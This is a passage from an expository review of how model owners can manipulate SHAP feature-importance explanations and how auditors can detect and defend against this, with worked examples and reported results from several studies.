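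The auditor can also check the average background prediction. In the neighbourhood example, it is 2.7 for the lender's background but 0.6 for all applicants, if none of them has missed a payment. A lender could still select records that change the SHAP values without changing this average.

An auditor can run a second estimator to catch manipulation that works on only one. Baniecki and Biecek describe an altered image that fooled one explanation method, while the average of three other methods was less affected. For SHAP, the most useful comparison pairs a gradient-based estimator with one that uses coalitions of features, since only the first can miss a steep step in the model's output.

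Agreement between KernelSHAP and Permutation SHAP is less informative. Permutation SHAP adds features one at a time in random orders, but it estimates the same coalition values, so both estimators will reproduce a ranking that someone has inverted by changing the model on hybrid inputs. The two estimators can also disagree without manipulation, so a mismatch does not prove it.

### Compare interventional with conditional SHAP

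Conditional SHAP can reveal a model that behaves differently on impossible inputs, because it averages only over records that could occur. For the record (1,1,0) in the three-feature example, with the four real records equally common, the results are as follows:

| Model | Form of SHAP | s | u | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Interventional | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered | Interventional | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
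| Either one | Conditional | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The two models agree on every real record, so their conditional values are identical, and s ranks first for both. Only the altered model's interventional ranking has u first.

This contrast gives the auditor a reason to examine the hybrid inputs, but it does not prove manipulation. The unmanipulated model f = a, which ignores a correlated feature b, can also produce opposite rankings under the two forms. Errors in estimating how the features depend on each other can also reorder the conditional values.

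Random noise can also change a ranking. In the multiplicity study's test on Diabetes, two runs of conditional SHAP had the same top three features in 84% of comparisons, compared with 77% for interventional SHAP. The estimators used different settings, so the gap does not show that conditional SHAP is inherently more stable.

### Compare hybrid inputs with real records

The auditor can also check the model outputs that go into SHAP. In the three-feature example, the hybrid input (1,0,0) differs from each of three real records in one entry. Two of those records receive a 1 and the other a 0. The original model outputs 1 for the hybrid, like the majority, but the altered model outputs 0.

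Carmichael and Scheirer built an automatic detector on this idea. It needs only the model's decisions and a set of real records that the auditor has collected. For each input, it finds the 15 most similar real records and calculates a score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{D_{\text{other}}}{D_{\text{other}}+D_{\text{same}}}$$

D_same is the distance to the farthest of these neighbours with the same decision as the input, and D_other is the distance to the farthest with a different decision. The score is 1 if all neighbours received the same decision as the input and 0 if none did.

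The detector then compares the scores of real records with those of the explainer's hybrid inputs. It uses the areas under the two cumulative score curves, which in effect means subtracting the mean score of the hybrids from that of the real records. A large positive gap suggests that the model treats hybrids differently. Carmichael and Scheirer tested it on models with and without the kind of alteration that Slack and colleagues had introduced:

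| Dataset | SHAP, no attack | SHAP, attack | LIME, no attack | LIME, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| German Credit | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

For SHAP, any alarm threshold from 0 to 0.12 catches every attack without a false alarm. For LIME, the threshold must lie between 0.11 and 0.12 to do the same. LIME's artificial inputs are less realistic, so even an unaltered model behaves oddly on them and is harder to tell apart from a manipulated one.

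The absence of false alarms is encouraging but rests on only three unattacked models per explainer. With no false alarms in three independent cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. Carmichael and Scheirer repeated the experiments ten times with little variation, but they used the same three datasets and identified the safe thresholds from the same results. Their models also followed very simple rules, and a more complex unattacked model may extrapolate strangely to hybrid inputs and trigger a false alarm.

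The detector needs fairly little data. On COMPAS, it worked almost as well when it learned normal behaviour from only 10% of the data, and its results stabilised at about 1,000 hybrid inputs. The main practical burdens are collecting realistic records and paying for queries to the company's system.

Carmichael and Scheirer did not test attacks that a company uses only occasionally. They cite Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, who tried to detect false explanations of image classifiers by comparing them with explanations from 35 other networks and concluded that detection is difficult without knowledge of the subject. Carmichael and Scheirer's detector also cannot catch a biased choice of background data, because the model then behaves normally on every input.

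### Look at what happens to real people

The most direct check ignores SHAP and compares the model's outputs for real records. For the altered three-feature model, these are:

| s | u | t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output column is a copy of the s column, so among people with the same s, changing u makes no difference to the real decisions. The SHAP ranking nevertheless put u first for (1,1,0).

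The auditor has to compare existing records instead of editing one entry and running the model again. Editing creates a hybrid input, and the altered model's outputs are misleading on such inputs. Starting from (1,1,0), changing s alone gives (0,1,0), and the output stays at 1. Changing u alone gives (1,0,0), and the output drops to 0. An auditor who relied on this test would wrongly conclude that u decides the outcome and s does not matter.

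Comparing real records can't isolate the effect of s, because no two records in the table differ only in s. When s changes and u doesn't, t changes too. The check shows that the decisions separate people by s, but it doesn't show which columns the program uses, because a model that outputs u XOR t would produce the same table.

Close matches also become scarce as features are added. Ten binary features besides s form 1,024 possible profiles, so a dataset of 1,000 people has fewer than one person per profile on average. The auditor must use approximate matches, and the company can argue that the remaining differences explain the decisions.

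### What changes when the auditor has white-box access?

An auditor who sees only a model's decisions and finished explanations may be unable to verify those explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study explanations that describe a model with a simple rule in a small region around one person. Checking such a rule requires the model's decisions for other people in that region, which may contain almost no one else. If a region includes half the population on each of 20 independent features, only about one person in a million falls inside it. They prove that the number of records needed can become prohibitively large, and conclude that a trustworthy audit requires more access to the model or its training data.

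Their theorem does not formally cover SHAP, because SHAP defines neither a region nor a simple rule within it. But an auditor with the same limited access could not recompute SHAP values either, because the coalition values depend on the model's outputs for hybrid inputs. In the three-feature example, the altered model's SHAP values are correct for a model that makes exactly the observed decisions, so the auditor would see no inconsistency.

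An auditor who can query the model with any input can run most of the checks. White-box access makes them more reliable because the auditor can run a private copy, so the company cannot limit the number of queries or respond differently once it notices an audit. With few features and a moderate number of records, the auditor can eliminate sampling noise by evaluating every coalition against the full background.

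The auditor still has to confirm that the copy is the model in use. A digital fingerprint of the parameters is a better test than comparing the copy's outputs with past decisions, which is not sufficient because two models can agree on every real record and differ on hybrids. Patel recorded a fingerprint that covered every split, threshold and leaf value in the forest, and checked it again after computing the explanations. An auditor could compare the copy's fingerprint with one from the company's live system.

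An auditor who knows the model's parameters can also run new tests. In a decision tree, the auditor can count how many real records reach each leaf. Ordinary training leaves at least one training record in every leaf, so a leaf that only hybrid inputs reach needs an explanation. In a neural network, the auditor can compare the slope for a feature at a real record with the effect of a full change in that feature. If the slope is zero but the full change reverses the decision, gradient-based SHAP is probably missing a steep step.

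An auditor with the training data might also retrain the model honestly and compare the two rankings. A difference would not prove manipulation, because honest retraining changes rankings too. In the multiplicity study, retraining the model generally changed the explanations on German Credit and Diabetes more than redrawing the background did. The auditor would have to retrain several times to establish a separate noise floor for the model, and a company that had manipulated its model could still claim that its ranking was an unusual result of honest training.

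## Which defences make SHAP harder to manipulate, and what do they cost?

An auditor who catches a manipulated ranking still needs a trustworthy one to replace it, and cannot get it by reading the explanation more closely. Baniecki and Biecek describe an experiment in which 140 people gave 3,500 answers about whether a model had judged film reviews correctly, and manipulated explanations deceived many of them. Researchers have therefore tried to change how SHAP fills in missing features, combine it with another method, or build models whose explanations are harder to disturb. Each approach stops only some kinds of manipulation.

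### Averaging only over records that can occur

Conditional SHAP never runs the model on impossible records, provided that it uses the correct distribution. An owner who changes the model's outputs only on such records therefore cannot affect it. In the lender's three-feature example, t = s XOR u in every real record, and the original and altered models both output s for all four of them. If those four are equally common, the coalition values for the applicant (1,1,0) are the same for both models:

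| Known features | Matching real records (s, u, t) | Outputs | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 |
| s = 1 | (1,0,1), (1,1,0) | 1, 1 | 1 |
| u = 1 | (0,1,1), (1,1,0) | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| t = 0 | (0,0,0), (1,1,0) | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| any two | (1,1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| all three | (1,1,0) | 1 | 1 |

The expected output jumps from 1/2 to 1 once s is known, or once both u and t are known. Feature s causes the jump when it comes first or second, which happens in four of the six possible orders, so its SHAP value is 4/6 × 1/2 = 1/3. Feature u causes the jump only in the order t, u, s, and feature t only in the order u, t, s, so each gets 1/12. The decisive feature, s, therefore ranks first again. The other three records give the same absolute values, so s also ranks first globally, whereas interventional SHAP had s and u tied for the altered model.

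The drawback is that conditional SHAP gives credit to u and t, although the model uses neither on real records. A model that computed u XOR t and never read s would get the same three SHAP values. Conditional SHAP can therefore show that the lender's decisions carry information about sex, but not that the model reads the sex column.

The lender can still influence the SHAP values through the data it supplies. If it adds a copy of s under a harmless name, the SHAP value of s falls from 1/3 to 5/24 and the copy ties with it for first place. If it supplies only records with s = 1, every coalition value becomes 1 and all SHAP values become zero. Bounds by Lin and colleagues also suggest that conditional SHAP is less robust than interventional SHAP to small changes in the input.

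#### When matching records run out

With only four possible records, we can look up the matches. In real data with many features, matches soon run out, and hardly anyone has exactly the same income. Software therefore has to estimate, for every coalition, how the features depend on each other, and errors in the estimate reintroduce impossible records.

The three-feature example shows how much error the ranking can tolerate. Suppose that, for every coalition, a faulty estimate draws a share ε of the replacement values independently of the known features and the rest correctly. By linearity, the SHAP values are then a mixture of the conditional and interventional ones. For the altered model, the conditional values are 1/3 for s and 1/12 for u, and the interventional ones are 1/8 and 3/8, so

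$$\phi_s-\phi_u=(1-\varepsilon)\tfrac14-\varepsilon\,\tfrac14=\tfrac14-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

Feature s stays first as long as fewer than half of the draws are wrong. The margin is this large because s alone decides the outcome. If two features were closer in importance, a smaller error could reverse them. The auditor should also make its own estimate of the dependence, because a lender who supplies the estimate can use it to influence the ranking.

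### More realistic replacement values

Several teams have looked for simpler ways to keep the hybrid inputs plausible. Baniecki and Biecek review four such methods for defending SHAP against the attack by Slack and colleagues, in which a model recognises hybrid inputs and treats them differently.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues draw replacement values from records similar to the one being explained instead of from the whole population. A hybrid record that gives a 40-year-old the work experience of a 42-year-old is much harder to recognise as artificial than one that uses a 20-year-old's. But this narrower comparison can hide discrimination if nearly all similar applicants are of the same sex.

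Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja use data generators, which are models that learn to produce realistic artificial records. They tested the generators on the same three datasets as the original attack.

Blesch and colleagues replace missing features with "model-X knockoffs", artificial versions that preserve each feature's relationships with the others. This avoids implausible combinations of values, but it only works when the features vary somewhat independently. In the lender's data, any two columns determine the third, so the only valid knockoff of s is s itself. Replacing s with its knockoff therefore changes nothing, so SHAP has no effect to measure.

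Carmichael and Scheirer keep the usual hybrids but remove those that their detector flags as abnormal. Baniecki and Biecek reproduce an example from the Communities and Crime data in which removing them largely restored the original explanation, with the white share of the population as the main influence.

According to Baniecki and Biecek, neighbourhood sampling and knockoffs defend SHAP against the attack, and data generators make SHAP more robust. They don't report the share of records for which the sensitive feature returned to first place, so their survey can't show which method works best. A defence that stops the original attack may still fail against an owner who knows the new sampling method and trains a classifier to recognise its output. An auditor can check for this weakness by training such a classifier and measuring how well it separates the sampled records from real ones.

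### Multiplying SHAP by LIME

A model built to fool one explanation method may not fool another. Chauhan and colleagues use this difference in SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's SHAP value by its LIME coefficient. They preferred multiplication to a weighted average because they expected an average to lose information when the two methods disagree.

The following invented numbers show how the product behaves when a model tries to hide its use of race behind a decoy:

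| Methods fooled | Race, LIME × SHAP | Decoy, LIME × SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP only | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.02 × (−0.4) = −0.008 |
| LIME only | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 |
| Both | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.16 |

A feature ranks high only if both SHAP and LIME assign it substantial importance. When the attack fools only SHAP, race stays clearly in first place. When it fools only LIME, race and the decoy feature are almost tied, because a near-zero value from either method greatly reduces a feature's combined score. When it fools both, the decoy ranks well above race.

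On the COMPAS data, the combination's "explanation accuracy", as Chauhan and colleagues call it, stayed above 0.8 until the attacker's classifier reached an F1 score of about 0.75. The combination stayed accurate as long as LIME did, well past the point where SHAP alone begins to fail, and then declined as gradually as SHAP.

However, Chauhan and colleagues tested SHLIME on classifiers built to fool LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that a fair test would need one built to fool SHLIME. Without that test, they cannot support their claim that SHLIME is more reliable even against more sophisticated attacks. They also did not check how well SHLIME explains unmanipulated models, though they suspect it may do somewhat worse than SHAP.

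The products are also harder to interpret because they lack the efficiency property and their signs can mislead. SHAP values can be negative, although Chauhan and colleagues describe them as lying between 0 and 1, and two negative values multiply to a positive one. The sign of a SHLIME value therefore does not show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

### Training a model for stable rankings

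A small change to an input can easily reorder two features if their importance scores are nearly equal or change quickly around that input. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, train neural networks to avoid both conditions. They measure stability by "explanation thickness", which is roughly how much of the area around an input keeps one feature ranked above another.

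Let h_ij(x) be the score of feature i minus the score of feature j for the input x. To calculate the thickness, we draw a nearby input x′, move along the straight line from x to x′, and record the share of the line on which i stays ahead. We then average over many choices of x′:

$$\tilde\Theta_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\int_0^1\mathbf{1}\bigl[h_{ij}\bigl((1-t)x+t\,x'\bigr)\ge 0\bigr]\,dt\right]$$

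The bold 1 equals 1 when i ranks at least as high as j, and 0 otherwise. A thickness of 1 means the order never flips.

The definition also applies to SHAP values. In the earlier sine example, a ranks first for the original input and b for the altered one. Along the line from the original input to the altered one, a stays first for 56% of the way, so the thickness for this one altered input is 0.56.

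A count of flips has no useful gradient for training, so Chen and colleagues replace it with the average gap along the line. This average can be misleading. In the sine example, it is 0.063 in favour of a, although b leads by 0.274 at the end of the line.

#### What the training changes

Chen and colleagues prove that the average gap is at least as large as the gap at x minus a penalty for curvature. The training therefore minimises

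$$\text{classification error}-\lambda_1\sum_{i\in\text{top }k}\ \sum_{j\notin\text{top }k}h_{ij}(x)+\lambda_2\lVert H(x)\rVert$$

averaged over the training inputs, where H is again the Hessian. The second term widens the gaps between the k most important features and the rest, and the third reduces the curvature. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each matters compared with accuracy. Everything is calculated at x itself, which is much cheaper than sampling many nearby inputs or attacking every training example at each step.

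The experiments assumed a white-box attacker who tries to push features out of the top k without changing the predicted class. The table shows the percentage that stayed in the top k:

| Data | Top k | Ordinary training | Wider gaps only | Wider gaps and less curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 8 of 28 | 87.6% | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| Bank marketing | 8 of 18 | 83.0% | 100.0% | 80.4% |
| COMPAS | 8 of 16 | 84.2% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
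| Handwritten digits | 50 | 59.0% | 82.8% | 85.7% |
| Brain networks (ADHD) | 50 | 45.5% | 60.7% | 71.6% |

The defence helped most on the digits and brain networks, where ordinary training gave the least stable rankings. On the bank data, adding the curvature term left the ranking slightly less stable than ordinary training did. *Robust Ranking Explanations*, a workshop version by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), suggests that with few features, reducing the curvature also narrows the gaps. On COMPAS, giving the network a smooth activation function worked better than either version of the defence, with 99.5%.

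These percentages are easier to achieve than they look. Two random sets of eight features drawn from the same 16 share half their members on average. The measure also ignores order within the top k, so a feature could rise from eighth place to first and the overlap would still be 100%.

A defence may also appear much stronger than it is if it is tested only against attacks designed to change the scores as much as possible. For the ordinary network on the brain data, 81.1% of the top features survived such an attack, compared with 45.5% for one aimed at the ranking.

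#### Accuracy, and what it means for SHAP

Chen and colleagues report that their networks stay accurate, and they kept accuracy fairly high for almost all the networks they compared. They also found that widening the gaps in an existing network takes at most ten more passes through the training data. This raised the overlap under attack to 100% on Adult Income and the bank data and to 97.8% on COMPAS. They stopped the extra training if accuracy or agreement with the original ranking fell too far.

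The main experiments used plain gradients as the explanation. Tests with SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients led to similar conclusions, but none of the experiments used SHAP. The Integrated Gradients results suggest that this training might also help GradientSHAP, but they do not show that it would help KernelSHAP. As the sine example showed, a stable gradient ranking does not guarantee a stable SHAP ranking. The training does not work on ordinary decision trees because they have no useful gradients.

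Baniecki and Biecek list SHAP among the methods that Wicker and colleagues tested, and describe the Wicker group's approach as certifying that no misleading explanation exists within a given set of inputs or model parameters.

Training for stability also requires an honest owner. It protects a ranking against someone who alters the input, whether or not the ranking accurately describes the model's decisions. An owner can use the same kind of gradient penalty to deceive, as Dimanov and colleagues did when they retrained networks to hide the networks' use of gender.

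### A certificate for voting ensembles

A random-subspace ensemble shows a base model many random subsets of an input's features, hides the rest each time, and takes a majority vote. An attacker who changes a few features affects only the subsets that contain them, so the vote is hard to overturn. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, use the same votes to explain the prediction. (They are not the Wang and Jia who studied data valuation.)

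Their method divides each vote for the winning label equally among the k features visible in that subset. With d features in total, the score of feature i is

$$\alpha_i=\frac1k\Pr(i\text{ visible and vote for the winning label})=\frac1d\Pr(\text{vote for the winning label}\mid i\text{ visible})$$

Suppose an application has three features, a, b and c, and the base model takes two at a time as input. It votes to refuse whenever a is one of the two. Two of the three possible pairs include a, so the ensemble refuses with a vote share of 2/3. Feature a gets a score of 1/3, and b and c get 1/6 each.

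The scores add up to the vote share, but b and c receive credit even though they never affect a vote, so EnsembleSHAP does not satisfy the null-player property. Wang and Jia accept this because they prove that the scores have the same order as the Shapley values of the vote share. That order uses signed values, so it can differ from a SHAP ranking by absolute value.

The explanation takes about 0.03 seconds because it reuses existing votes. Ordinary SHAP would have to run the whole ensemble for every coalition, so 1,000 coalitions with 1,000 votes each would require a million runs of the base model. The ensemble itself still takes a lot of computation, with 1,000 runs for each prediction in the main text-classification tests.

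This design makes the hybrid-input attack harder, because the prediction and the explanation come from the same partly hidden inputs. It also needs no background data, so no one can manipulate the explanation by selecting that data. But an owner can still change which subsets produce votes for a label without changing the majority. In the example, if the base model voted to refuse whenever its input included b, the vote share would still be 2/3, but b would rank first.

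#### What the certificate guarantees

Wang and Jia's certificate applies to an attacker who changes the predicted label by altering at most T features of an input. It guarantees that at least a certain number of the altered features will rank among the top e, so the attacker cannot hide all of them.

Suppose 90% of the subsets vote for the correct label and 10% for another. To overturn the majority, the attacker must switch at least 40% of all subsets to the other label. Every switched subset contains at least one altered feature, so the altered features together gain a lot of credit for the new label. An unaltered feature gains credit only when it shares a subset with an altered one. The altered features are therefore easier to find when the subsets are small, the original vote was clear and the attacker changed few features.

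For images, Wang and Jia treated small square patches as the features. Each subset showed 5% of the patches, and the explanation listed the top 5%. The table gives the average share of altered patches certain to appear in that list:

| Images | Accuracy without attack | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

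The guarantee is statistical because it relies on a sample of 10,000 subsets per image. The guarantee also appears to reduce accuracy. The 72% accuracy is low for CIFAR-10, a fairly easy set of small images, probably because the base model sees so little of each image at a time.

Wang and Jia also tested a backdoor attack on film reviews, in which trigger words planted in the training data change the model's prediction. EnsembleSHAP's five highest-ranked words included 89% of the trigger words on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values that explained the base model rather than the ensemble. By Wang and Jia's theorem, exact Shapley values for the ensemble's vote share would rank the words in the same order as EnsembleSHAP, so EnsembleSHAP's real advantage is that it takes little computation.

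#### Rank inversion lies outside it

The certificate applies only when the attack changes the prediction, so it does not cover attacks that alter the feature-importance ranking but keep the predicted label.

Suppose each subset shows 5% of the features, and 80% of the subsets containing any given feature vote for the winning label. Every feature then has a score of 0.8/d. If an attacker changes one feature so that every subset containing it votes for that label, its score rises to 1/d, the maximum, and it ranks first. The overall vote share rises only from 80% to 81%. The certificate does not rule out such a change, though whether one exists depends on the base model.

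The bounds by Lin and colleagues cover changes that preserve the prediction, but they are usually too loose to guarantee a particular feature ranking. The EnsembleSHAP certificate does not cover attackers who change more than T features or alter the base model.

### Using a model that people can read

A lender could avoid the problem by using a model that needs no separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin made a well-known case for such models in 2019. As Baniecki and Biecek summarise it, the underlying criticism is that explanation methods cannot describe a black-box model faithfully.

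The lender reduced the SHAP value of the applicant's neighbourhood from 3 to 0.3 by choosing the background data. But anyone who can read the formula for the risk score, 3a + b, can still see that the neighbourhood adds three points and a missed payment adds one.

A readable summary of a complex model does not offer the same protection. Baniecki and Biecek describe a study in which Lakkaraju and Bastani approximated a black-box model with simple rules. Because the features were correlated, different sets of rules could closely match the model's outputs. People trusted the model less when the rules included gender or race, and more when the rules included features relevant to the task.

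Even a fully readable model can mislead. In the bank example from Anders and colleagues, a redundant tax column made gender look minor. A careful reader could undo this by replacing taxes with 40% of income, which brings the weight of income back from 4.1 to 0.1. The rule "output u XOR t" is harder to interpret because sex does not appear in it. A reader has to examine the data as well as the formula to discover that the rule separates the lender's applicants by sex.

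Baniecki and Biecek answer the criticism by noting that explanation methods have been useful in autonomous driving, drug discovery and the study of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. A short formula is unlikely to replace a network that interprets camera images. A readable model is much more realistic for a credit score with ten columns, and the lender has little reason to prefer a black box if the readable model is about as accurate. Publishing the readable model may still help applicants see which entries to misstate.

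The successes in science, such as the study of AlphaZero, also come from researchers who want to understand the model and gain nothing from a false explanation, whereas a lender accused of discrimination might gain from one.
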